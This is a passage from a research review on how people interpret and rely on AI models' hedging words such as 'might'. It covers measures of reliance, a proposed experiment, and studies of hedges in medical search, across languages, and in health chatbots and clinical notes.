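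This is a failure to separate the speaker's information from one's own. Belem and colleagues illustrate it with two headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024 for invented reports in which scientists call a conclusion "probable". In the headline about human activity being the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. In the headline about early vaccination raising the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. The second headline misreports how sure the scientists in the story were, though a reader may prefer the weaker wording for a false claim.

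The people in this study seem to have separated the speaker's information from their own better than those who called a reasonable "might" claim false because they knew more than the speaker. A likely reason is that Belem and colleagues asked explicitly what the speaker believed, whereas people asked "Is what she said true?" can choose whose information to use.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared how 19 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, interpreted 11 expressions of probability with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers to most other expressions, and the largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human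 average is misleading, though, because people's answers cluster near zero, where "possible" means "barely possible", and near fifty, where it means "could go either way".

Petridis and colleagues gave the models each word by itself, with no statement to believe or disbelieve, so they didn't retest the effect that Belem and colleagues found. They checked the models' consistency by asking for a word that matched a number and later asking what number that word stood for. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

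A model may still use "possible" differently from the definition it gives. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of the average probabilities that people assign to 115 expressions, then asked models to answer test questions using such expressions. If people's probabilities fit the models' usage, answers with higher-probability expressions should have been right more often. This held to some extent in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the probabilities were worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

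They then developed a method that learns a value for each expression from how often the model's answers are right, rather than taking the human numbers as correct. In the simplest case, where every answer contains one expression, the best value for "possible" is the share of answers containing "possible" that are correct. This is close to what the programmer needs for her calculation. The researchers report that models often use "possible" to express less uncertainty than people do, which is consistent with the gap between 51 and 37. But they had prompted the models to use a list of uncertainty expressions, so the values may not hold for hedges that models produce unprompted.

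Developers can also make models use hedging words as people do. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a review of 35 common expressions to choose a hedge that matches the model's confidence. That would correct an average difference between models and people, but readers would still disagree with one another about what "likely" means. Adding a number helps. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues had 924 people interpret words from a standard that US intelligence agencies use. People's readings matched the standard 66% of the time on average when the text gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", and 32% when it gave no range.

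## How do experiments measure whether a user defers to a model?

A user may understand a hedge and still ignore it, so studies of reliance look at what people do with a model's answer. It is hard to know what they would have done without it. If the programmer opens module X after reading the assistant's reply, she may be deferring to the assistant, or she may have already planned to open it because of the trace.

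### Answering once or twice

In the simplest design, people see a question together with the model's answer and then give their own. This resembles ordinary use, since people often ask a chatbot before they have formed a view. But the design only measures agreement. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that agreement doesn't distinguish people who relied on the model from people who would have given the same answer without it.

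Researchers can estimate the average effect of a model's advice by randomly choosing some people to receive none. Suppose 80% of programmers who read an assistant's reply blame module X, as the reply does, and 70% of those who see only the trace also blame it. The reply then changed about one answer in ten on balance, far fewer than the 80% who agreed with it. This comparison doesn't identify which individuals deferred. Researchers can also randomly vary the wording to test whether people agree less often with "might" than with a plain statement.

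Most researchers who study individuals ask each person for two answers. In the judge-adviser system, a person (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice and then answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then read an AI's prediction and explanation before giving a final prediction and confidence rating. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps and four used a one-step procedure, including two that used both.

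Researchers can use the two answers to calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Asking about confidence both times helps a little in these cases, because a person who keeps their answer may still become more confident in it.

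Having to answer before seeing the advice may also change how people treat it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defends the requirement because it stops people from anchoring on the recommendation and neglecting their own judgement. However, some chatbot users probably do that, so two-step experiments may underestimate everyday reliance.

Results also depend on whether participants get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers adjusted to how reliable the assistant was. In a second experiment without this feedback, the assistant's helpfulness made no difference by the final trials. Studies with feedback are therefore a better guide to the behavior of programmers, who usually find out where a bug was, than to that of patients, who may never learn whether a chatbot's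 advice was right.

### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that the bug is in module X. The assistant says 40%, and she revises her estimate to 25%. Her weight of advice is (25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 10% and 1 if she had moved to 40%. If the assistant had also said 10%, the denominator would be zero, so weight of advice can't measure reliance when the user and the assistant already agree.

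People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the distance when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as a rational use of advice because averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy. One explanation for the shortfall is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If that is correct, an assistant that names the suspicious lines of the trace should have more influence than one that only gives a figure.

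The average weight a person gives to advice can hide how they use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. That person's average weight is 0.3, although they never compromise between the advice and their own judgment. To study individuals, the researchers had 89 people repeatedly estimate the proportions of blue and orange pixels in a display, with a machine's recommendation each time. A simple averaging rule described most people's behaviour best.

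The result also depends on how the weights are averaged. Suppose a person moves 10 points towards advice that is 40 points away, and later moves all 4 points towards advice that is 4 points away. Her weights are 0.25 and 1, which average about 0.63. A regression that pools the two rounds gives about 0.26, because it counts large gaps more heavily. For this reason, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports both a pooled weight and weight of advice.

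Hedges also make weight of advice hard to calculate, because the formula requires a number for the advice and "might" doesn't specify one. If the programmer moves from 10% to 25% after reading "The bug might be in module X", her weight of advice is 0.5 if "might" means 40%, but 0.33 if it means 55%. A researcher should therefore ask each participant how likely the speaker seems to think the claim is, and use that answer in the formula.

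Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the person was right to move toward the advice. If the programmer has a conclusive test that rules out module X, the correct weight is zero, however good the assistant is.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

Some experiments ask people to accept or reject a recommendation. Love and colleagues describe one by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs and could use their own judgement or a decision aid's. They preferred their own, although the aid was more accurate. A forced choice shows which source people prefer, but not how strongly. Accepting a hedged claim is also ambiguous. A programmer who clicks "accept" under "The bug might be in module X" may only be agreeing that this is possible, or may plan to look there first.

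A researcher who knows which advice was right can separate good decisions to accept it from bad ones. Suppose the programmer works on 100 bugs, each in one of two modules. For each bug, she guesses the module, reads the assistant's reply and answers again.

| | Assistant right (70 bugs) | Assistant wrong (30 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first guess matches the assistant's, and she keeps it | 45 | 15 |
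| Her first guess differs, and she switches | 15 | 6 |
| Her first guess differs, and she keeps it | 10 | 9 |

Suppose a user answers 100 questions with help from an assistant that is right on 70 of them. Her final answer agrees with the assistant's 81 times, but she would have agreed 60 times without its help. She accepts 21 of the 30 wrong answers, so her overreliance is 70%. She rejects 10 of the 70 right ones, so her underreliance is 14%.

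This calculation blames the assistant for too much, because she would have made 15 of those 21 mistakes alone. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies nevertheless scored reliance in this way, by comparing the advice with the final answer. Another ten used a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which counts only the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. It produces two scores:

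- Relative AI reliance is the share of her wrong first guesses that she corrects when the assistant is right: 15 / (15 + 10) = 60%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of her right first guesses that she keeps when the assistant is wrong: 9 / (9 + 6) = 60%.

The last two studies asked whether the AI's influence on decisions was beneficial or harmful overall.

The programmer abandons 6 of the 15 correct guesses that the assistant contradicts, or 40%. The review's appendix uses another formula, which divides those 6 by all 40 initial disagreements and gives 15%. Her overreliance is 70%, 40% or 15%, depending on the definition, so percentages that different studies call "overreliance" may not be comparable.

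Discrimination is the difference between the two acceptance rates. The programmer accepts 86% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so her discrimination is 16 percentage points. Someone who accepted everything would score zero. If the assistant starts hedging and her acceptance falls to 66% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, her overreliance drops by 20 points, but her underreliance rises by the same amount and she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study therefore needs to report both rates to show whether hedges help.

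Some researchers use signal detection theory for this, which gives one score for how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and another for how readily they accept answers in general. The first score is usually:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The programmer's original score is 1.07 − 0.52, or about 0.54. A score of zero would mean no discrimination.

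A single score for appropriate reliance can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% to 66.9% of trials, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But the AI was right in 75% of trials, so a participant could have scored 75% by accepting all the advice without evaluating it.

### Rating a recorded exchange

Participants can also read someone else's conversation and rate it, as they did in the Fat Tony experiments and in Banks's study of the phrase "As a large language model". This lets researchers control the exact wording and what everyone in the story knows, and include dangerous advice without putting anyone at risk. The design works well for asking whether a claim was true or reasonable.

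When someone reads an assistant's answer to another person's question about a bug, what she says she would do is much weaker evidence about deference than what a user actually does. She is only predicting her own behavior, and she didn't ask the question and won't lose time if the answer is wrong. She may also pay more attention to the assistant's performance than to the bug. Beddor and Egan found that this kind of difference in purpose can change whether people call a "might" claim true.

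### Real conversations

Records of real conversations show people using models for their own purposes. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from 98,007 conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model labelled a message "checking" if it asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?", "challenging" if it disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on without doing either. Of the 368,644 messages that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

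Hedges made little difference to these figures. Biswas and Lin compared hedged and unhedged answers, controlling for topic, answer length, model and several other factors. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after hedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the checking ratio was 8% higher and the challenging ratio was 14% lower. Programmers may therefore be a little more inclined to ask about a hedged answer than to dispute it.

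Users may check hedged answers because the questions are difficult, not because of the hedge, since models could hedge more on difficult questions. Checking and challenging were also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged about 71% of the time or more. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers therefore partly means comparing different people and tasks.

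The records also don't show whether the answer was right or what the user thought beforehand, so they can't be used to calculate overreliance. A programmer who reads the code of module X herself and then asks about something else is counted as accepting the answer, but if she closes the chat without replying, she isn't counted. The labels are also uncertain. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the sampled "checking" labels and 92% of the sampled "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such messages the model missed.

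Long conversations often have no single moment when the user accepts or rejects an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's text remains in the user's final version, tracking its influence from message to message, and recording follow-up questions and clicks on sources. For the bug, the programmer's code editor might provide the most useful record, since it could show whether she opened module X, how long she spent there and what she changed.

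### What people say they do

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them students who used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". This figure isn't directly comparable with the 28.7% in the conversation records, which is a share of messages rather than people. The records also miss any checking outside the chat, and survey respondents may overstate how careful they are.

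Pyae found almost no correlation between how much people trusted a chatbot and whether they checked its answers (0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae measured each with a single survey question, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but asking people how much they trust a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether they check its answers.

People can also prefer one source of advice without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding how much to donate to charity preferred advice from a language model to advice from a person. But donations by people who had the model's advice were no different from donations by people who had human advice or none.

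*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. The programmer might doubt the reply about module X, run a test that misses the mistake, and then rewrite the module anyway. All 18 studies in the paper's table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Most of them therefore can't show whether a hedge that changes reliance does so by making people doubt the answer or check it.

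Measuring behaviour can't entirely replace self-report, because asking people is the only practical way to find out whether they think a claim is true or reasonable.

### A proposed experiment

To test whether users judge a model's "might" by the model's information or their own, an experiment would have to vary what the model has seen separately from what the user has seen. The design below is a proposal.

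Participants play the programmer and earn a bonus for finding the bug quickly. They all see the trace and learn that a colleague has run a conclusive test on module X. The test cleared the module, but the result goes at random to the participant, the adviser, both, or neither. Participants always know whether the adviser has the result. The adviser then says, "The bug might be in module X."

For half of the participants, the adviser is a coding assistant, and for the rest it is a human engineer with the same record of past successes. Both groups read identical advice, because the adviser's label alone can affect how people respond. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites evidence that people adjust less towards the same information when its source is described as statistical rather than human.

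Participants answer four questions in random order:

- Is what the adviser said true, false or impossible to tell?
- Was it reasonable for the adviser to say it?
- How likely is it that the bug is in module X?
- Which module will you open first?

Participants who haven't seen the test result then see it and answer the question about truth again for the same statement. The table shows what each theory predicts. Where it lists two answers, the second is the one participants give after seeing the result.

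| Theory | Neither has the result | Only the participant | Only the adviser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker contextualism | True, then true | True | Can't tell, then false | False |
| Group contextualism (adviser and participant) | True, then true | False | Can't tell, then false | False |
| Simple relativism | True, then false | False | True, then false | False |
| Objectivism | Can't tell, then false | False | Can't tell, then false | False |

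Other theories make looser predictions. If a "might" claim has several readings at once, participants can defend either verdict when only they have the result, so their answers should be split. Beddor and Egan's flexible relativism predicts more "false" answers in that group if the participant wants to find the bug, and more "true" answers if she is assessing the adviser. Testing this would also require varying her purpose. Simple expressivism makes no prediction about truth, but implies that participants will stop treating module X as a candidate once they know the result.

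The least certain prediction is that participants will answer "can't tell" when only the adviser has the test result. A participant who trusts the adviser may assume that it would not have used "might" if the test had cleared the module, and so answer "true" whichever theory is correct. Her second answer is more informative because by then she knows what information the adviser had.

The reasonableness question tests whether people judge the adviser's claim by the information the adviser had. If they do, their ratings should be high whenever the adviser lacks the result, even if the participant has it. Lower ratings when only the participant has it would mean that people blame the adviser for not knowing something it had no access to. The probability question tests whether people defer to information they can't see. Participants should give module X a higher probability when only the adviser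 has the result than when neither does, because an adviser that still says "might" after seeing the result seems to have grounds for it. A participant who has the result but opens module X first either is deferring against her own evidence or has misunderstood the test.

The theories of "might" give no reason to expect different verdicts for the engineer and the assistant if they have the same information. A difference could mean that people credit the assistant with knowledge from its training, or that they don't think it makes claims at all. The question about reasonableness should include the option "this question doesn't make sense here" so that participants can report the second view.

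Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the adviser says "The bug is in module X" without a hedge, which would show how much of any effect is due to the hedge. In the second, the test misses one fault in twenty, so "might" is still true even though the probability is only about 3%. People who call the claim false in that case are probably treating "might" as a claim about likelihood.

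The main experiment has 16 groups, one for each combination of two wordings, two kinds of adviser and four distributions of the test result. About 95 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% in the share who answer "true". Testing whether the participant's information matters 20 points more for one kind of adviser than for the other would require about twice as many people per group, or roughly 3,000 in total.

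## Do hedges stop users from accepting wrong answers?

Hedges seem to make people less likely to accept a model's wrong answers, but many still do. The most detailed evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment with a fictional medical search engine. Later studies looked at hedges in other languages, scores and highlighting that show a model's uncertainty, and different ways of presenting health advice. Most of them didn't test hedging words, so here they mainly help show when a warning changes what people do.

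### The medical search experiment

In September 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no questions about medical facts that most people don't know. They could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw an answer to each question, with links, from "AI system A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chosen the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

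One group saw no AI answers, and another saw only AI answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was wrong.

| Result | Plain answers only | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
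|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the system's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Participant reported using their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but they weren't significant. People who never saw the system's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time. Seeing plain answers raised agreement by 22.5 points, and first-person hedges removed only about 6 of those points.

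The group without AI had the highest accuracy. Nearly everyone in it searched the internet, while most people with AI answers didn't. People with AI answers still spent longer on each question (2.1 minutes with plain answers, compared with 1.6 minutes without AI). Seeing an AI answer seems to have discouraged people from looking for a better one.

Kim and colleagues also separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the system was wrong gave the same answer as the system. The table shows how often people did this, with and without a hedge.

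| Group and type of answer | Gave the system's answer when it was right | Gave the system's answer when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
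| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

People who saw only unhedged answers gave the system's wrong answer 67% of the time, nearly twice as often as people who hadn't seen that answer. About half of people still accepted a wrong answer when it was hedged.

The last column measures discrimination, which was higher for hedged answers than for plain ones in both groups. A randomly placed hedge can't itself help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so any improvement must come from what they did after reading it. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. In Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations, people also checked slightly more often after hedged answers. However, the breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

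### When relying less causes more mistakes

People who stop relying on an answer have to rely instead on what they know or can find out. This helped them in the medical experiment, because people without AI were right 74% of the time and the system only 50%. If a system is usually right, relying on it less can lead to more mistakes.

The figures above allow a rough estimate of how good a system has to be before people benefit from seeing its answers. Let a be the share of questions that the system gets right, and suppose that people treat its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. Their expected accuracy is:

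with plain answers: 0.885a + 0.330(1 − a)

without AI: 0.779a + 0.647(1 − a)

People who see plain answers would get about as many questions right as people without AI if the system were right about 75% of the time. If the system were right 90% of the time, they would get about 83% of questions right, compared with 77% for people without AI.

Impersonal hedges lowered users' accuracy by 11.7 points when the system was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the system was wrong. Randomly placed impersonal hedges would therefore raise average accuracy only if the system was right less than about 57% of the time. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 when it was wrong, so the threshold for them is about 74%. If the system was right 90% of the time, each randomly placed impersonal hedge would lower expected accuracy by about 9 points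 and each first-person hedge by about 2. These estimates are crude, because people would probably learn to trust a better system more. They also don't apply to a system that hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

The programmer could lose out in the same way. In the earlier example of 100 bugs, where the assistant was usually right, she ended up with 69 right answers. If hedging made her 20 percentage points less likely to accept the assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, she would end up with 61.

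People can also fail to benefit from a model that performs well. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary sources of information. A hedge that only made these users more doubtful might widen the gap between their performance and the models'.

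### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their evidence is mixed. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group with plain answers, and the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When hedged and plain answers are compared within each group, impersonal hedges had the larger effect. They lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't a significant change.

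A first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure" describes the system, so it could make people wary of all the system's answers, including those without a hedge. This would explain why the first-person group accepted only 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. An impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear" describes the subject, which gives people less reason to doubt the system's other answers. The impersonal group also accepted 67% of the wrong answers that had no hedge.

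The participants' explanations fit this account. Asked when and why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a difficult question (52%, compared with 41%). However, the groups contained different people, and the experiment was not designed to test this account.

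A few participants thought the system hedged to seem human, protect its credibility or avoid liability, rather than to comment on the evidence. A user who interprets a hedge this way has little reason to check the answer.

The first-person hedges that Oba and Berger tested made the speaker seem more confident, but "I'm not sure" didn't. On a 5-point scale, participants' confidence in the system's answers averaged 3.95 with plain answers, 3.80 with impersonal hedges and 3.66 with first-person hedges. Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person wording strengthens whatever message it carries. If so, it would make "I would recommend" more persuasive and "I'm not sure" a more effective warning. They add that developers may want to avoid first-person expressions of confidence for the same reason.

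### Hedges in other languages

A hedge may be a weaker warning in a language whose speakers hedge often. To test this, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in each of their two languages. With each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", without the answer, and chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later.

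In all four languages, people relied more on strongly worded openings than on weak ones. But reliance on every kind of opening that expressed certainty or doubt, including hedges, was higher in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to Japanese speakers' tendency to hedge by default. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese when the researchers prompted it to express its certainty. Annotators classed 59% of its Japanese expressions as weak, but 96% of its English ones as moderate or strong.

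People who constantly hear hedges in Japanese could learn to discount them, much as listeners in the gumball experiments adjusted to a cautious speaker. A company that translates its assistant's English hedges literally may therefore give Japanese users a weaker warning than English speakers get.

Leaving out hedges wouldn't prevent overreliance. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, so a model can encourage overreliance without claiming to be certain.

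They also estimate the risk of overreliance by multiplying two rates. In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong, and participants relied on strongly worded openings 66.3% of the time, for an estimated risk of 7.5%. In Japanese, the rates were 14.9% and 78.9%, for an estimated risk of 11.7%.

These percentages are calculated from two rates that come from different sets of questions, not observed directly as errors. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That is plausible when they can't see the answer, but Kim and colleagues' participants could see it, and they accepted wrong answers much less often than right ones.

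### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. If an assistant explains in five steps why a bug might be in module X, the programmer would like to know which step to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways to show users this with scores and highlighting instead of hedging words. Its 192 participants, who all had a university degree and had used language models, answered eight medical questions much like those in the earlier experiment. The model was again right on half of them.

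The first group saw the model's answers without any sign of uncertainty. The second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted, based on the probability the model assigned to each word.

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, possibly because it made the rest of the answer look reliable. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, since a model may split probability between two words that mean the same thing.

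The diagram didn't significantly change agreement, but people who saw it clicked links less often than those who were shown no uncertainty (32%, compared with 56%) and searched the web less often (25%, compared with 34%). One of them explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers put this group's click rate at only 12% and 20%. The direction is still worrying, because a detailed account of the model's uncertainty seems to have replaced people's own checking, whereas first-person hedges had led people to search more.

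The whole-answer score and the diagram also made people less confident in their final answers, without making those answers more accurate. But each display used a different visual design and a different method to estimate uncertainty, so either of these, rather than the level of detail, could have caused the effects. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the models' own estimates, which are often overconfident, so better estimates might have been more useful.

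Even when the model expressed no uncertainty, participants agreed with it only 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the earlier experiment. People may have become more wary of AI answers since 2023, and several participants mentioned mistakes they had seen before. The newer interface also had a search panel, which may have reminded them to check the answers.

### Warnings and reasons

Blanchard and colleagues' review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it considered, although they are among the easiest for an organisation to add. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, the warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

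More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tends to fail, which helped them spot errors and decide when to rely on it in three kinds of task. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and others found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, but explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete.

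*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) shows how persuasive a short explanation can be. The researchers interviewed 200 adults on a campus in Bangalore, India. Participants read conversations between invented patients and two chatbots about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. One chatbot followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended treatments that are common in India but go against the guidelines, such as antibiotics for the cold.

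In the first phase, 54% of 100 participants preferred the chatbot that recommended customary treatments, which isn't significantly different from an even split. In the second phase, the chatbot that followed the guidelines added a sentence about the customary treatment to each of its recommendations. For the toddler, it acknowledged that antidiarrhoeal medicine works quickly but said the medicine isn't recommended for children under two. This time, 85% of another 100 participants preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines.

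Neither chatbot hedged, but some participants' comments suggest how they might react to one that did. They associated short, direct instructions with competent doctors, and one said that offering the patient options made the advice "not really believable or serious". For such users, "I'm not sure" could make good advice less convincing without giving them a reason to accept or reject it. The added sentence gave such a reason and addressed what participants already believed about the treatment.

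However, the explanation always accompanied the correct advice, so the study shows that an explanation can persuade people, but not that it helps them recognise a mistake. An equally fluent explanation of why a child needs antibiotics might also have persuaded them.

### Health workers and clinicians

People with medical training don't always check a chatbot's advice against their own knowledge. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan screenshots of chatbot advice and asked whether they would follow it. Half of the advice was wrong. On routine questions, such as when to vaccinate a baby, the workers accepted 85% of the correct advice and 59% of the incorrect advice. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they accepted 62% of the incorrect advice.

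The researchers also varied whom the chatbot seemed to speak for. The table shows how much of the advice the workers accepted.

| Source presented by the chatbot | Routine: correct advice | Routine: incorrect advice | Harder: correct advice | Harder: incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Most health workers in the area | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| One fellow health worker's story | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
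| The health department | 91% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

Each percentage is based on only about 15 answers, so the exact values aren't reliable, but the last two rows differ greatly. The health department's version was formal and directive, yet the workers rejected nearly all of its mistakes, so assertive wording doesn't always lead to overreliance. Some workers said the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training.

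Another explanation is that the framing also changed what the chatbot claimed. A false statement about official guidelines conflicts with what the workers had learned about them, but a story about a colleague who stopped counselling a reluctant family could be true, even if her example was a bad one to follow. In both explanations, the workers rejected bad advice when something prompted them to use their own information. A hedge could have the same effect on a user who has relevant information, as the programmer does after her test, but this study didn't include hedges.

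Doctors who use AI to draft their notes are better placed to catch errors, because they were at the appointment and have to approve the text. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the final versions at University of California Health. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. The most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly", which occurred 71 times.

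These figures suggest that clinicians often found the drafts too certain, but part of the increase in hedging terms reflects longer text. In the sections with hedges, the average length rose from 12.8 to 19.8 words after editing, while the number of hedging terms per 100 words hardly changed, going from about 5.5 to 5.3. The list of terms also included words such as "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt.

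Among sections where clinicians changed the hedging terms in rewritten passages, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. So at least some clinicians adjust a draft's level of certainty instead of simply accepting it. But they may do this for reasons other than accuracy, since clinicians in earlier interviews described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. The study also didn't record whether the drafts were right, so it can't show whether hedges in a draft help clinicians notice mistakes.

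### Do people want to use a system that hedges?

In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. On a 5-point scale, willingness averaged 2.91 in the first-person group, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges, and both differences were significant. One participant called the system "very non-committal". Yet the three groups gave similar ratings for how capable, honest and well-meaning the system was.

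Whether this does harm depends on what people use instead. In the experiment, people without AI were right 74% of the time, about the same as those who saw first-person hedges (73%), so a user who gave up on the system and searched for herself would lose very little accuracy. People who saw only plain answers were right 64% of the time, so she would probably do worse if she switched to an equally inaccurate system that never hedged.

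Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which chatbot design protects them from mistakes. The health workers in Rajasthan strongly preferred the chatbot that told stories about a fellow worker, although they accepted nearly all of its wrong advice and it led to the most mistakes. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the health department's chatbot won only 11.

Hedging doesn't always reduce trust, however. Rathi and colleagues cite *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), by Xu, Song and Lee, as evidence that people trust a model more when it expresses a medium level of uncertainty. The system in the medical experiment hedged half of its answers, including half of its correct ones. Users might tolerate hedges better if there were fewer of them, but the model would then need to hedge the answers most likely to be wrong.

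## Do models hedge in the right places, and what happens when they do not?

The researchers in the medical search experiment placed hedges at random. Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers.

### What good placement is worth

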